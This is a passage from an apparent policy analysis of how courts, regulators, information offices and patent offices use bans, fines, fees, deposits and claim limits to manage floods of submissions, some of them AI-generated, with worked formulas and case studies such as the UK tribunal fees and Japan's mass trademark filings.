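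Two people send a very large share of the tips. The figures for 2025 come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and those for 2023 and 2024 from Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*. All figures are approximate.

| Fiscal year | Tips from two people | Tips from everyone else | Share from the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,000 | 11,000 | 39% |
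| 2024 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 56% |
| 2025 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 44% |

The SEC's annual report confirms that the same two people were responsible in 2024 and 2025. Everyone else sent about a third more tips in 2025, after no growth the year before, but the pair's tips obscured this change.

The SEC can permanently bar a person from its whistleblower programme, but the rule covers award claims, not tips. Under eCFR's *Eligibility and forms*, the usual ground is three or more award applications that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. The rule doesn't apply to someone who sends 12,000 useless tips and never claims an award. The SEC has good reason to keep accepting tips from anyone, since a single good one can expose a fraud, but it still has to deal with the useless ones.

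The rule gives several chances even to people who do claim awards. Staff must warn them about each of their first three bad applications, and an application withdrawn within 30 days does not count, so a person who withdraws all three can send at least three more before being barred on this ground. The first two people barred had each filed hundreds of frivolous applications and ignored repeated warnings, according to the SEC (2021). In another case, the SEC barred someone who kept withdrawing claims and resubmitting them. It barred five people in 2025. Because the SEC keeps whistleblowers' identities secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the two who sent so many tips were among them.

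Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bar on initiating and participating in claims*, the Copyright Claims Board, a US tribunal for small copyright disputes, can ban a person from bringing or taking part in claims if they act in bad faith more than once in 12 months. A person whom the board orders to explain such conduct has 14 days to respond.

### Vexatious information requests

Section 14 of the UK Freedom of Information Act lets an authority refuse a request that is vexatious or that repeats an earlier one too soon. In a 2012 case about a requester named Alan Dransfield, a tribunal identified four things to consider when judging whether a request is vexatious: the burden on the authority, the requester's motive, the value of the request, and any harassment or distress to staff. Because the law treats requests, not people, as vexatious, an authority cannot ban a requester and has to assess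 each new request. Under section 17, however, it does not have to send another refusal notice if it has already sent the requester one on this ground and a further notice would be unreasonable.

This test protects a persistent campaigner who has a serious purpose, but it depends on staff judgement. If AI makes letters longer and angrier, as Griffin suspects it does in court, staff may mistake an ordinary requester for a hostile one.

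The US federal freedom of information law has no exception for vexatious requests, but some states have their own rules. In Connecticut, an agency can ask the state's information commission to excuse it from answering a vexatious requester for up to a year. In Illinois, anyone who sends the same office 50 requests in a year, 15 in 30 days or seven in a week becomes a "recurrent requester", and the office gets 21 working days to respond instead of five. Requests for news or academic research do not count toward these limits. Under the Illinois rule, staff do not have to argue about motives and the requester still gets an answer, but the office's work is only delayed, not reduced.

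### Fines for false citations

Courts can also punish filers for what a filing contains. Damien Charlotin's database of invented citations had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In many of these cases, the court only gave a warning.

The largest American penalty against a lawyer in the database is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company that analysed the data in October. Kaste (2026), in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, appears to describe the same case, but gives the figure as $109,700 and calls it a possible record. The total includes the other side's costs. The judge had found that it was a cover-up to delete the invented cases but leave in the legal claims they supposedly supported.

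Most penalties are far smaller. Vaquill found a dollar figure for only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. Fines have also become less common as a share of cases. Langham (2026) counted 97 fines in 524 American cases in 2025 and 58 in 668 cases in the first seven months of 2026, a drop from 19% to 9%, though some of the newer cases may still end in a fine.

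A fine deters someone from skipping the check if:

chance of being caught × chance of a fine × size of the fine > cost of checking

If judges catch half of all false citations, and a lawyer who is caught has a 9% chance of a $3,000 fine, the expected fine is $135. For a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, that justifies only 27 minutes of checking. Lawyers have more to fear from professional discipline and bad publicity, which can end a career.

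Neither threat does much to deter people without lawyers, who account for more of the American entries (885) than lawyers do. Those who trust a chatbot's citations don't know about the risk, and judges are often lenient with them. New York's courts have not imposed big fines on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). A fine would be hard to collect from someone like Sauve, who lives in his car and told the New York Times that he planned more AI-written filings.

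People with modest savings or a house are more exposed. Mealey's reports in *Panel Affirms $65K Attorney Fee And Costs Award* (2026) that in July 2026 a Florida panel upheld an award of more than $65,000 in legal fees and costs against a woman without a lawyer whose brief showed signs of AI use. The award went to a lawyer she had sued, so it was not a fine for using AI.

Courts can penalise a person who has no money by dismissing their case. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case brought by a man who had repeatedly ignored warnings about AI errors and court rules (Mealey's, *11th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Case For Repeated Errors, Fake Cites*, 2026). Dismissal affects rich and poor alike, but it does the most harm to people with the strongest claims.

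### Whether the penalties work

In April 2026 Charlotin told Kaste that the rate of new cases was still increasing, and the fines seemed to have little effect. But his later figures show a decline, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had recorded 117 in the fourth quarter by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter.

Some of that fall may disappear as more cases are added to the database. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). About 230 older decisions therefore seem to have been added later, and the counts for recent quarters may rise in the same way. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's list of confirmed and suspected cases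 grew from 76 in early September (Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 by 28 October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Charlotin attributes any decline largely to better AI tools, not to the penalties. That is plausible, although in tests by Liu and colleagues, the free version of ChatGPT invented more citations in late 2025 than in mid-2024. Fines may still have helped by making lawyers check their work. But lawyers who are still careless have already missed a great deal of publicity about false AI citations. In August 2026 a Florida appeal court wrote in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026) that such citations had become a "ubiquitous subject" of lawyers' training courses.

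Since 15 June 2026, Florida has required everyone who signs a court filing, including people without lawyers, to make a certification that covers AI use. Judges can punish a false certification after a hearing, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026). Because people see the certification when they file, it could reach those who never hear about fines. Comparing Florida's cases before and after the requirement took effect with those of similar states would help show whether it works.

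Even if false citations stopped entirely, courts would still have most of their reading to do. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases of them, "all things considered", and the 2,334 worldwide over several years are few compared with the 41,490 self-represented suits that reached American federal courts in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of polished filings in which every cited case exists but nobody has thought through the argument. A judge has to read these filings closely to discover that the reasoning is poor.

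### The cost of waiting for abuse

Bans and fines don't burden ordinary filers the way fees, identity checks and harder forms do. If the example office banned its 20 heavy filers, all 2,500 genuine filers could carry on as before. The drawback is that the office can act only after the abuse has happened, and must spend time proving it.

Suppose each ban takes two months and 15 hours of staff time. Banning all 20 filers would take 300 hours and then save nearly 2,000 hours a month. But during those two months, they would send 8,000 submissions, which would take 4,000 hours to read, or four months of the office's entire capacity.

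New abusers will also replace the banned ones. Once arrivals are steady, the reading load from heavy filers is:

hours a month = new heavy filers a month × months until a ban × hours each one demands a month

Each heavy filer takes up 100 hours of the office's time a month. If five new ones appear every month and each ban takes two months, they take up 5 × 2 × 100 = 1,000 hours a month, which is all the time the office has, even though it eventually bans every one of them. If each ban took two weeks, they would take up about 250. An office can speed up its paperwork, but it still has to give people a fair chance to reply before banning them.

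A temporary cap would limit the damage while that happens. If the office read only ten submissions a month from anyone facing a ban, each person's submissions would take five hours to read instead of 100, and the total would fall from 1,000 hours to 50. Preparing the bans, at 75 hours a month, would then take more time than reading the submissions.

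## Fees in courts, tribunals and information requests

A fee applies from the first submission and, unlike a filing ban, requires no proof of abuse. If the example office charged $10 a submission, a claimant who files once would pay $10, and one who files 200 times a month would pay $2,000 a month. Splitting the 200 among false names would not lower the total, so a flat fee, unlike a cap, works without an identity check.

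### How a fee sorts people

With F for the fee, a person now files if:

p × B > c + F

Like any other burden on filing, a fee can deter a stronger claim while letting a weaker one through. If the only cost is a $10 fee, someone with a 90% chance of recovering $10 gives up, while someone with a 1% chance of winning $5,000 files.

A fee is also a greater burden for people with less money. Ten dollars is 1% of a monthly income of $1,000 but 0.1% of a monthly income of $10,000, so the fee may deter only the poorer of two people with identical claims.

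Price elasticity measures how strongly people react to a price:

elasticity = percentage change in submissions ÷ percentage change in price

If a court raises its fee from $100 to $110 and filings fall from 1,000 a month to 950, the elasticity is −5% ÷ 10%, or −0.5. Monthly fee income rises from $100,000 to $104,500. If filings fell to 850 instead, the elasticity would be −1.5 and income would drop to $93,500. A fee that raises a lot of money therefore tends to remove few submissions.

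The formula doesn't work when a service used to be free, because any fee is then an infinite percentage increase. British officials planning fees for employment tribunals instead estimated how many fewer claims there would be for every £100 charged.

### UK employment tribunals, 2013 to 2017

Employment tribunals hear disputes about pay, dismissal and discrimination at work. Bringing a claim was free until 29 July 2013, when the government introduced one fee for filing and another for a hearing. It mainly wanted users to bear some of the cost, but it also hoped for earlier settlements and fewer weak claims. The amounts for a single claimant appear in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the judgment that later struck them down:

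| Type of claim | Filing fee | Hearing fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A: simple disputes, such as unpaid holiday pay | £160 | £230 | £390 |
| Type B: unfair dismissal, discrimination, equal pay | £250 | £950 | £1,200 |

Employment tribunal claims by individuals fell by 66% after fees were introduced, from about 54,000 in the year to June 2013 to 18,000 in the year to September 2014, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017). A year later they were 68% below the pre-fee level. The ministry estimated that the improving economy alone would have reduced claims by about 8%, to nearly 50,000. The 18,000 claims actually made were about 64% below that.

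Before the fees began, officials assumed that each £100 in fees would reduce claims by 1% to 5%. The table applies those rates to the full fees and compares the results with the first-year fall in complaints of each type.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall expected at 1% per £100 | 4% | 12% |
| Fall expected at 5% per £100 | 20% | 60% |
| Actual fall | 69% | 61% |
| Actual fall per £100 of the full fee | 18% | 5% |

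The higher assumption looks accurate for type B, but only if people expected to pay the whole £1,200. Relatively few claims reach a hearing, so many people may have thought mainly about the £250 filing fee. In that case, type B claims fell by 24% for each £100 in fees, and type A claims by 43%. Officials had also expected most claimants to get a discount, which makes their forecast look even worse.

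Fees may not explain all of the long-term fall in cases. Since spring 2014, people have had to contact Acas, a publicly funded conciliation service, before they file. The tribunals handled about 59,000 cases in the last year before fees and 18,000 in 2016/17. By 2022/23, more than five years after fees ended, the number had recovered only to 33,000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Introducing fees in the Employment Tribunals and the Employment Appeal Tribunal* (2024). Conciliation and a stronger job market probably prevented some claims, and some workers may not have known that filing was free again.

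### Which claims disappeared

Small claims were hit hardest. A tribunal would normally order the employer to repay a winner's fees, but many employers ignored the tribunal's orders. A government study found that only about half of successful claimants received their full award even after enforcement action, and about a third received nothing. If r is the chance that the employer pays, taking a claim to a hearing is worthwhile only if:

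p > F ÷ (r × (B + F))

The next table takes r as one half and leaves out the claimant's time. The last column shows how the £55 fee the government proposed in 2024 would have changed the result.

| Amount at stake | Full fee | Chance of winning needed | Chance needed with a £55 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 in unpaid wages | £390 | 88% | 20% |
| £900, the median award for unpaid wages in 2013 | £390 | 60% | 12% |
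| £4,831, the median award for race discrimination before fees | £1,200 | 40% | 2% |

Some workers had to pay fees to bring claims that might win them no compensation. A worker who wanted a written statement of their terms of employment had to pay £390 to get a hearing, and one who was refused rest breaks had to pay £1,200. Tribunal judges told the ministry that claims of this kind had fallen more than others.

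Awards changed as the formula predicts. Before fees were introduced, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards below £3,000. By 2015/16, only 8% led to awards that small, and the median award had risen to £13,760.

The fees did not make the remaining claims stronger on average. The success rate fell from 16% in June 2013 to 12% in January 2014, and was only about 13% in September 2015. Unsuccessful outcomes rose from around 20% in October 2012 to more than 30% two years later, although this trend began before the fees. These rates are only a rough guide to merit because many strong claims settle. But they do not support the idea that fees mainly kept out weak cases, and the government conceded this in court.

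### Why so few people got help with the fees

Fee remission, the British term for a fee waiver, was supposed to protect poorer claimants. Officials expected about 77% of claimants to get full or partial remission, but only 15% did in the first months. After the ministry simplified the application, the share still reached only 29%.

The rules on fee discounts excluded many people with modest means. Anyone whose household had £3,000 in savings paid the full fee, regardless of income. A woman who lost her job through discrimination could therefore lose her discount because of her redundancy payment. A couple who both worked full time on the minimum wage would normally get no help with the fees for a type A claim.

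Applying for help with fees was also difficult. In the first months, only 24% of applications for the type A filing fee succeeded, compared with 64% in early 2016. The minister could waive fees in exceptional circumstances, but did so only 31 times in a year when individuals brought 86,130 claims.

### The UNISON judgment

UNISON, a trade union, challenged the fees, and seven Supreme Court judges unanimously struck them down in July 2017. Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment, accepted that a government may charge for tribunals and discourage frivolous cases, but held that Parliament had not authorised the minister to set fees that created a real risk of keeping people from justice.

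The government argued that no individual had given evidence of being unable to pay. Its own review had estimated that 3,000 to 8,000 people who failed to settle through Acas said they had not filed a claim because they could not afford the fees. Ministers replied that these people might have been able to pay by spending less on other things. For one example family with two children, that meant going without new clothes, personal goods and social activities for about a month.

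Reed held that a fee is affordable only if people can reasonably pay it, and that families should not have to give up ordinary spending for long periods to enforce their rights. He also found that a fee can prevent access to justice even for someone who has the money, if it makes a claim irrational to pursue. He wrote that no sensible person would pay £390 to pursue a £500 claim unless they were virtually certain of winning and receiving the money.

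Reed also criticised the government's economic argument that higher fees would recover more of the tribunals' costs. He answered that income depends on how much higher fees reduce the number of claims, an effect officials had greatly underestimated. They had expected to recover about a third of the costs but recovered 13% after discounts. Lower fees might have raised as much money and kept out fewer people.

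The fees did not increase the share of claims that were settled either. Acas settled 33% of claims in the year before the fees began and 31% in 2015/16. Some observers thought employers were delaying settlement to see whether the worker would pay the fee.

Officials had also treated a tribunal claim as a private service that benefits only the people involved. Reed pointed out that the government's written argument relied on more than 60 earlier cases that others had brought. Employers also have more reason to obey the law and negotiate fairly if their workers can sue. The UK Supreme Court also found that the higher type B fees discriminated indirectly against women, who brought a larger share of those claims.

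The ruling still allows some fees, but it makes a fee hard to defend when it is high compared with the sum in dispute. At the time, English county courts charged £50 for online claims of up to £300, and more for larger ones. A sliding scale like this keeps small claims possible, but it also makes filing many of them cheap.

### The £55 proposal

In January 2024 the Conservative government proposed a flat £55 fee for a tribunal claim, with no hearing fee. A group of claimants would have shared a single fee. The government expected to raise between £1.3 million and £1.7 million a year, about 2% of the tribunals' £80 million running costs.

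The Labour government considered a similar plan in 2025, but the justice secretary, David Lammy, then said bringing a case would remain free. Rogerson, writing in the Law Gazette, suspected the small income was not worth a fight with the unions.

Claims have since grown quickly, rising 39% in a year, and the backlog of individual claims reached 64,000 in March 2026 (Scottish Legal News, *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*). By the end of June, the backlog was 70,000. The tribunals received 28% more claims that quarter than a year earlier, but they also closed 6% fewer cases (Young, 2026, *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*). Judges have blamed AI for more and longer submissions, though they describe the evidence of its effect on complexity as anecdotal (EconoTimes, 2026, *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK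 Reports Savings*).

The earlier fees give only a rough idea of what a £55 fee would do now. If each £100 charged reduces claims by 5%, a £55 fee would reduce them by about 3%. The reduction would be about 10% at a rate of 18% per £100, and about 24% at 43%. Even a 24% reduction would do little more than cancel the latest annual rise. Chatbots may also have made people less sensitive to a fee, since those who no longer need to pay for advice have more money left for filing.

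### Information requests in Ireland and Australia

A person who asks for public records often has no money at stake, so even a small fee can outweigh the personal benefit. From July 2003 Ireland charged €15 for each request, except when people asked for records about themselves. A review by the public body cost another €75, and an appeal to the Information Commissioner cost €150.

The commissioner reported in 2004 that requests had fallen by more than half overall, and by about three-quarters among those that now required the fee. The same law also let the government keep more records secret, which may explain some of the fall. In 2014 Ireland abolished the €15 charge and reduced the other two charges to €30 and €50. Requests rose by more than a third in 2015, but by then the law also covered more public bodies.

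The fee fell heavily on journalists, who file often and may find nothing. A reporter who sent 100 requests a year would have paid €1,500. If one of those requests exposed wasted public money, most of the benefit would have gone to people who had paid nothing. Reed's point about tribunal claims also applies here.

Australia dropped its A$30 application fee for information requests in 2010. In September 2025 the government introduced a bill that would allow new fees, except when people request their own records, and would end anonymous requests. Ministers said that staff spent more than a million hours a year on requests, and blamed automated requests for part of the burden. That figure does not show how much of the work came from AI.

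Critics said ministers had offered little evidence of automated requests, and that charges would make it harder for journalists and ordinary citizens to hold the government to account. In late 2025 the main opposition Coalition and the Greens opposed the bill, which left it without enough votes in the Senate.

Schmitz and colleagues use the Australian plan as an example of an apparently effective response to flooding, but they say elsewhere in the paper that Australia had only considered the fees, so the plan can't show whether charging works. Ireland's experience suggests that charging would reduce requests, but not that it would mainly remove automated ones.

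### Prisoners' lawsuits in the United States

The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 shows what happens when people with almost no money have to pay. Before the law, federal courts could waive the whole filing fee for a poor prisoner. Now the prisoner must pay it in instalments:

1. The court works out the prisoner's average monthly deposits and average balance over the past six months, and takes 20% of the larger figure as a first payment.
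2. The prison then sends the court 20% of each month's income, whenever the account holds more than $10, until the prisoner has paid the full fee.
3. A prisoner with no money at all can still file, but owes the fee if money arrives later.

The fee under this system is $350. A prisoner who receives $20 a month pays $4 a month and needs more than seven years to pay the full fee. A prisoner with two cases pays toward both fees at the same time, so the monthly deduction doubles.

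The act also requires prisoners to pay the full fee in advance once judges have dismissed three of their suits or appeals as frivolous, malicious or legally insufficient. This "three strikes" rule exempts only prisoners in imminent danger of serious physical injury. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that a dismissal counts as a strike even if the prisoner is free to correct the claim and file it again. A prisoner with a real grievance may therefore have to pay the full fee in advance because of three badly drafted complaints.

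Law professor Margo Schlanger found that prisoners' federal filings fell by 43% between 1995 and 2001, while the number of people in prisons and jails grew by 23%. Courts dismissed a larger share of the remaining suits, and fewer ended in settlement. If the law had mainly removed hopeless suits, the remaining ones should have done better.

The fee was not the only cause, because the act also requires prisoners to complete the prison's own complaints process before suing and limits what their lawyers can earn. A prisoner who misses a short internal deadline can lose a good case, which would reduce both the number of filings and their success rate. The act therefore shows that a package of barriers can cut the number of claims sharply without raising the share of strong ones, but it does not isolate the effect of the fee.

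### Why the $405 federal fee has not stopped the surge

People outside prison pay $405 to file a federal civil suit, about double the median fee in state courts, according to Shah and Levy. Suits by people without lawyers have risen steeply despite the fee. It has gone up by only $5 since 2013, so it has fallen in real terms, while AI has cut the other costs of suing.

Suppose preparing a claim used to cost someone $1,500 in time and advice, and AI reduces that to $200. With the $405 filing fee, the total falls from $1,905 to $605. When people from different states sue each other under state law, federal courts can usually hear the case only if more than $75,000 is at stake. A 1% chance of winning $75,000 is worth $750, which is less than the old total but more than the new one, so a claim that was not worth filing before now is.

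The court would have to raise its fee by $1,300, to $1,705, to restore the old total. But a higher fee would keep out different people than the effort of learning the rules did. Someone with free evenings and no savings could once have learned the rules at a library, but could not pay $1,705.

A fee waiver protects some of these people. Applicants submit a sworn statement of their income, property, expenses and debts, and a judge decides whether they can afford to pay. Federal law sets no income limit, so courts can reach different decisions on applicants with similar finances. If the judge grants the waiver, the court must dismiss the suit as soon as it finds the case frivolous or legally insufficient, often before the defendant has to respond.

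The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver has fallen, so waivers explain little of the surge. But they make fees less likely to deter heavy filers. Someone with no money may pay nothing to file 200 suits, while a low-paid worker just above the judge's limit for a waiver pays $405 to file one.

Checking waiver applications also takes time. If 1,000 of the example office's 2,500 genuine filers applied and each application took ten minutes, staff would spend 167 hours a month on them. The office could avoid most of that work by accepting proof that an applicant already receives a means-tested benefit.

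### Deposits and rising charges

A refundable deposit makes the cost depend on the quality of the submission. If s is the chance that the office returns a deposit D, the expected cost is:

(1 − s) × D

Suppose the example office takes a $50 deposit with each submission and returns it unless the submission is frivolous. A genuine claimant with a 95% chance of a refund loses $2.50 on average. Someone who files 200 submissions a month and forfeits 90% of the deposits loses $9,000 a month. People should not forfeit the deposit just for losing a case, since many people with arguable claims lose.

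Even if the deposit is refundable, the claimant needs $50 at the start and may have to wait months in a backlog to get it back. The office also gains money each time it calls a submission frivolous, so someone outside the office should hold the deposits and hear complaints about refusals. People who write badly would face the greatest risk of losing their deposits.

Employment tribunals use a more selective deposit. If a judge thinks part of a claim has little reasonable prospect of success, the judge can order the claimant to pay up to £1,000 to continue with it, after considering what the claimant can afford. The claimant normally gets the money back unless that part fails for the reasons the judge gave. People with stronger claims pay nothing. However, a judge has to study a claim before ordering a deposit, so the system reduces the time spent on hearings but not the time spent reading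 claims.

Another design gives everyone some free submissions, then charges a rising fee for each one after that. The table compares it with the other designs. In the last row, the first two submissions each month are free, the third costs $1, the fourth $2, and so on.

| Design | Person who files once | Heavy filer who sends 200 a month | Needs an identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $10 fee | $10 | $2,000 | No |
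| $10 fee with waivers | $10, or nothing after proving low income | $2,000, or nothing after proving low income | To check income |
| $50 refundable deposit | $50 at first, $2.50 on average in the end | $10,000 at first, $9,000 on average in the end | No |
| Two free, then a rising charge | Nothing | $19,701 | Yes |

The rising charge is the only one of these that is free for someone who files once and expensive for a heavy filer. Someone with six separate problems in one month would pay $10, the same as a single flat fee. But a heavy filer who splits 200 submissions among 100 names pays nothing, so the design needs an identity check. An advice charity that files for many people would quickly reach the high charges unless the office counted submissions by client.

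### The Dutch reform of paid objections

The Netherlands reduced what intermediaries could earn from objections to home valuations, while leaving owners free to object. Dutch municipalities value every home each year and use the figure to set property tax. Owners can object without paying a fee, and when an objection succeeds, the municipality has to contribute to the cost of professional help. Firms built a business on filing objections at no charge to the owner and keeping the municipality's payment, which could be larger than the tax saved.

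Since January 2024, the standard payment for a successful objection has generally been a quarter of its former amount. The municipality also pays it to the owner instead of the firm, so the firm has to collect from each client. Both changes make bulk filing less profitable, but owners who file their own objections lose nothing. Schmitz and colleagues cite the reform as a narrow legal change aimed at intermediaries.

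This approach suits floods driven by intermediaries who earn a commission. It does little about owners who ask a chatbot to write their objections, because they would not have collected the payment anyway. Some owners who can't manage an objection alone may also struggle to find a professional willing to take a small case for the lower amount. A municipality could help them by publishing the sales prices behind each valuation, so they can check their own valuation for errors before objecting.

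## Patent and trademark offices

Patent and trademark offices have long charged for each application, and many patent offices also charge by the claim and page. They publish detailed counts of what they receive, some monthly. Their records show how applicants responded to fees, caps and penalties before chatbots, and whether filing has changed since.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years. The application describes the invention and ends with numbered claims, which define what the patent would cover. An examiner searches earlier publications, known as prior art, and should allow a claim only if it is new and not obvious. More claims require more searching, so a long list of them is a kind of qualitative flooding.

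Since January 2025, the USPTO has charged large companies $2,000 in basic fees for an ordinary application. Each claim beyond 20 adds $200, and each independent claim beyond three (one that doesn't refer to another claim) adds $600. Every 50 pages, or part of 50, beyond the first 100 adds $450. An application with 30 claims, four of them independent, and 140 pages costs $5,050.

Trademark examiners compare a proposed name or logo with those already on the register. A flood of applications takes up their time and can also harm people who never deal with the office. For example, a baker naming a new loaf has to avoid registered names even if nobody uses them.

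### How fees affect patent filing

De Rassenfosse and Van Pottelsberghe (2012) gathered data on patent fees since 1980 at the European, US and Japanese offices. They estimated a price elasticity of about −0.30, so a 10% higher fee goes with about 3% fewer applications. Their 2008 working paper, *On the price elasticity of demand for patents*, estimated −0.4, similar to the elasticity of household demand for oil or water. European fees fell sharply in the 1990s, and they concluded in that paper that lax fee policies had contributed significantly to the growth in patenting.

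If the elasticity stays constant at e, the effect of a larger change is:

new applications ÷ old applications = (new fee ÷ old fee)^e

Doubling the fee would cut applications by 19% at an elasticity of −0.30 and by 24% at −0.4. To halve applications, the fee would have to be about ten times as high at −0.30, or nearly six times as high at −0.4. The figures for halving extrapolate a long way from the estimates, but they suggest that moderate fee increases would not offset a large surge.

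The estimates also come from a time when most applicants paid a lawyer far more than they paid the office. If people respond to the total cost, then:

elasticity to the fee = elasticity to total cost × (fee ÷ total cost)

Suppose drafting an application costs $9,000 and the fee is $1,000. The fee is a tenth of the total cost, so a fee elasticity of −0.30 implies a total-cost elasticity of −3. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $1,000, the fee becomes half the total, and with the same response to total cost, the fee elasticity becomes −1.5. So fees might deter people who draft with chatbots more than the old estimates suggest, though these people may not respond to costs as companies did.

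Charges for extra claims target the length of applications rather than their number. The European Patent Office (EPO) charges for every claim beyond 15. At the rates it set in April 2024, claims 16 to 50 cost €275 each, so an application with 40 claims costs €6,875 more than one with 15. Applicants from other countries commonly cut their claims to 15 before filing in Europe.

A shorter list of claims can still take as much work to examine, because one claim can refer to several others. Suppose claim 2 adds a feature to claim 1, claim 3 adds one to "claim 1 or 2", claim 4 adds one to "any of claims 1 to 3", and so on. Each new claim doubles the total number of combinations, so n claims cover 2^(n−1) of them. Fifteen such claims cover 16,384 combinations, and the applicant pays no extra claim fee in Europe.

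Japan banned the nested version of these claims for applications filed from April 2022, partly to reduce examiners' work. The share of applications containing them fell from about 65% before the ban to about 2.6% in 2025, according to Sonoda & Kobayashi's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026). The Japan Patent Office (JPO) gives applicants free software to find these claims before filing. The rule is hardest on foreign applicants, whose home offices may allow such claims, but they can correct the claims before requesting examination.

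### Discounts for small filers

The USPTO takes 60% off most fees for small companies and 80% off for "micro entities". An individual usually qualifies as a micro entity if they have an income of no more than three times the national median household income and no more than four earlier patent applications. This cuts the basic fees from $2,000 to $400. Like the rising charge described for the example office, the limit on earlier applications gives occasional inventors a low price that people who file often lose.

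Applicants certify their own status, and the office does not routinely ask for proof. A filing firm could therefore claim the micro discount for hundreds of clients who do not qualify, saving $1,600 in basic fees on each application. A 2022 law set the penalty for a false claim at no less than three times the unpaid amount, or $4,800 here. At that minimum, false claims save money on average unless the office catches at least a third of them. Checking every applicant's income would catch more, but the paperwork would discourage some of the people the discount is meant to help.

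### The 2007 limits on claims and continuations

In 2007 the USPTO tried to cap part of its workload. Applications were rising, and the share it allowed fell from more than 70% in 2000 to about 42% in early 2009 (Gibson Dunn, 2009). Some of the work came from continuations, which are further applications that keep an earlier one's filing date but claim the invention differently. Applicants can use them to keep arguing for years after a rejection.

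The new rules would have allowed two continuations and one request for further examination per original application, and more only if the applicant could justify them. Applicants who wanted more than five independent claims, or more than 25 claims in total, would have had to search the prior art and explain why their claims were patentable over it.

The inventor Triantafyllos Tafas and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline sued over the rules, which met "near-universal opposition from the patent bar", according to Rivard (2009). Drug companies value continuations because they may learn only after years of trials which version of a compound works, and then want claims that cover it.

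The legal objection was that the office could regulate its own procedures but could not make substantive rules or take away applicants' rights, as IP Watchtower's *USPTO Rescinds Controversial New Patent Regulations* (2009) explains. A judge blocked the rules on 31 October 2007, the day before they were due to start, and made the order permanent in April 2008, according to Noonan (2009).

In March 2009 an appeal court partly disagreed. It held by two votes to one that the rules were procedural and within the office's power, as Jones Day's *Tafas v. Doll* (2009) reports. But it struck down the limit on continuations because it conflicted with section 120 of the patent statute, according to JD Supra. That section gives a continuation the benefit of the earlier filing date if it meets certain conditions, none of which limits the number of continuations. The dissenting judge would have struck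 down all the rules.

The full appeal court agreed to rehear the case, but the office's new director, David Kappos, withdrew the rules that October. He called them "highly unpopular from the outset", according to WilmerHale's *New PTO Director Responds to Complaints and Rescinds Proposed Rules*. In *A Welcome Change of Direction at the US Patent Office*, Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Gutierrez, praised the decision but accepted that the office still had to manage its backlog.

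The rules never took effect, so nobody knows how much work they would have saved. NIH capped grant applications with a notice, but the USPTO probably can't cap continuations unless Congress changes section 120. Instead, it now charges more for continuing applications filed late and for long lists of cited documents, according to JD Supra's *Strategic Prosecution in 2026*. A drug company can still file a late continuation if it thinks the claims are worth the fee, but a small inventor may not be able to afford one.

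### Unpaid trademark applications in Japan

Japan generally gives a trademark to whoever applies first, and an application could hold its place in the queue before the applicant paid. Ikuhiro Ueda, a former patent attorney, and his company, Best License, filed 24,500 applications in 2016 and 32,000 in 2017, according to Marks IP Law Firm's *The first individual in history to have filed over 100,000 trademark applications*. The 2017 filings made up 18.5% of all trademark applications in Japan that year. Masaki Mikami, the firm's founder, said in a 2021 interview that he had thought applicants had to pay the official fees (Marks IP Law Firm (2021)).

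The office eventually dismissed unpaid applications, but until then the real user of a name could find Ueda's application ahead of their own. Maruyama reports in *The rising tide of unusual trademark applications* that in May 2016 the office publicly warned trademark owners that other people might have applied for their marks.

A 2018 change in the law stopped applicants from transferring the filing date of an unpaid application to a new one. Ueda's filings dipped that year, but he and his company still filed 17,580 applications in 2020, compared with 602 by Sanrio, the company behind Hello Kitty, according to Asia IP. Most of Ueda's applications failed because nobody had paid the fees. At the basic price of ¥12,000 for one class of goods, the 2020 applications would have cost about ¥211 million.

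The fee did not deter Ueda because he could get a place in the queue without paying it. An office can prevent this by giving an application a filing date only once the fee arrives. A genuine applicant whose card payment fails could then lose a name to a competitor, so the office would also need to allow a few days to correct the payment.

### China's subsidised patents

For years Chinese local governments rewarded companies and inventors for obtaining patents. With S for a subsidy that the applicant receives if the office grants the patent, the condition for filing becomes:

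p × (B + S) > c + F

Filing an application for a worthless invention (B = 0) is still profitable if the expected subsidy exceeds the cost. If an application costs 2,000 yuan in fees and drafting, the subsidy is 3,000 yuan, and four in five applications succeed, the applicant makes an average profit of 400 yuan per application, or 400,000 yuan from a thousand.

China's patent office, CNIPA, calls such filings "abnormal" or "irregular". Its definition includes submitting several applications with obviously the same content, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025). CNIPA investigated 597,000 irregular applications, equal to about 10% of those filed in 2024, compared with 815,000 in 2021. The drop is encouraging, but the count also depends on how hard officials looked.

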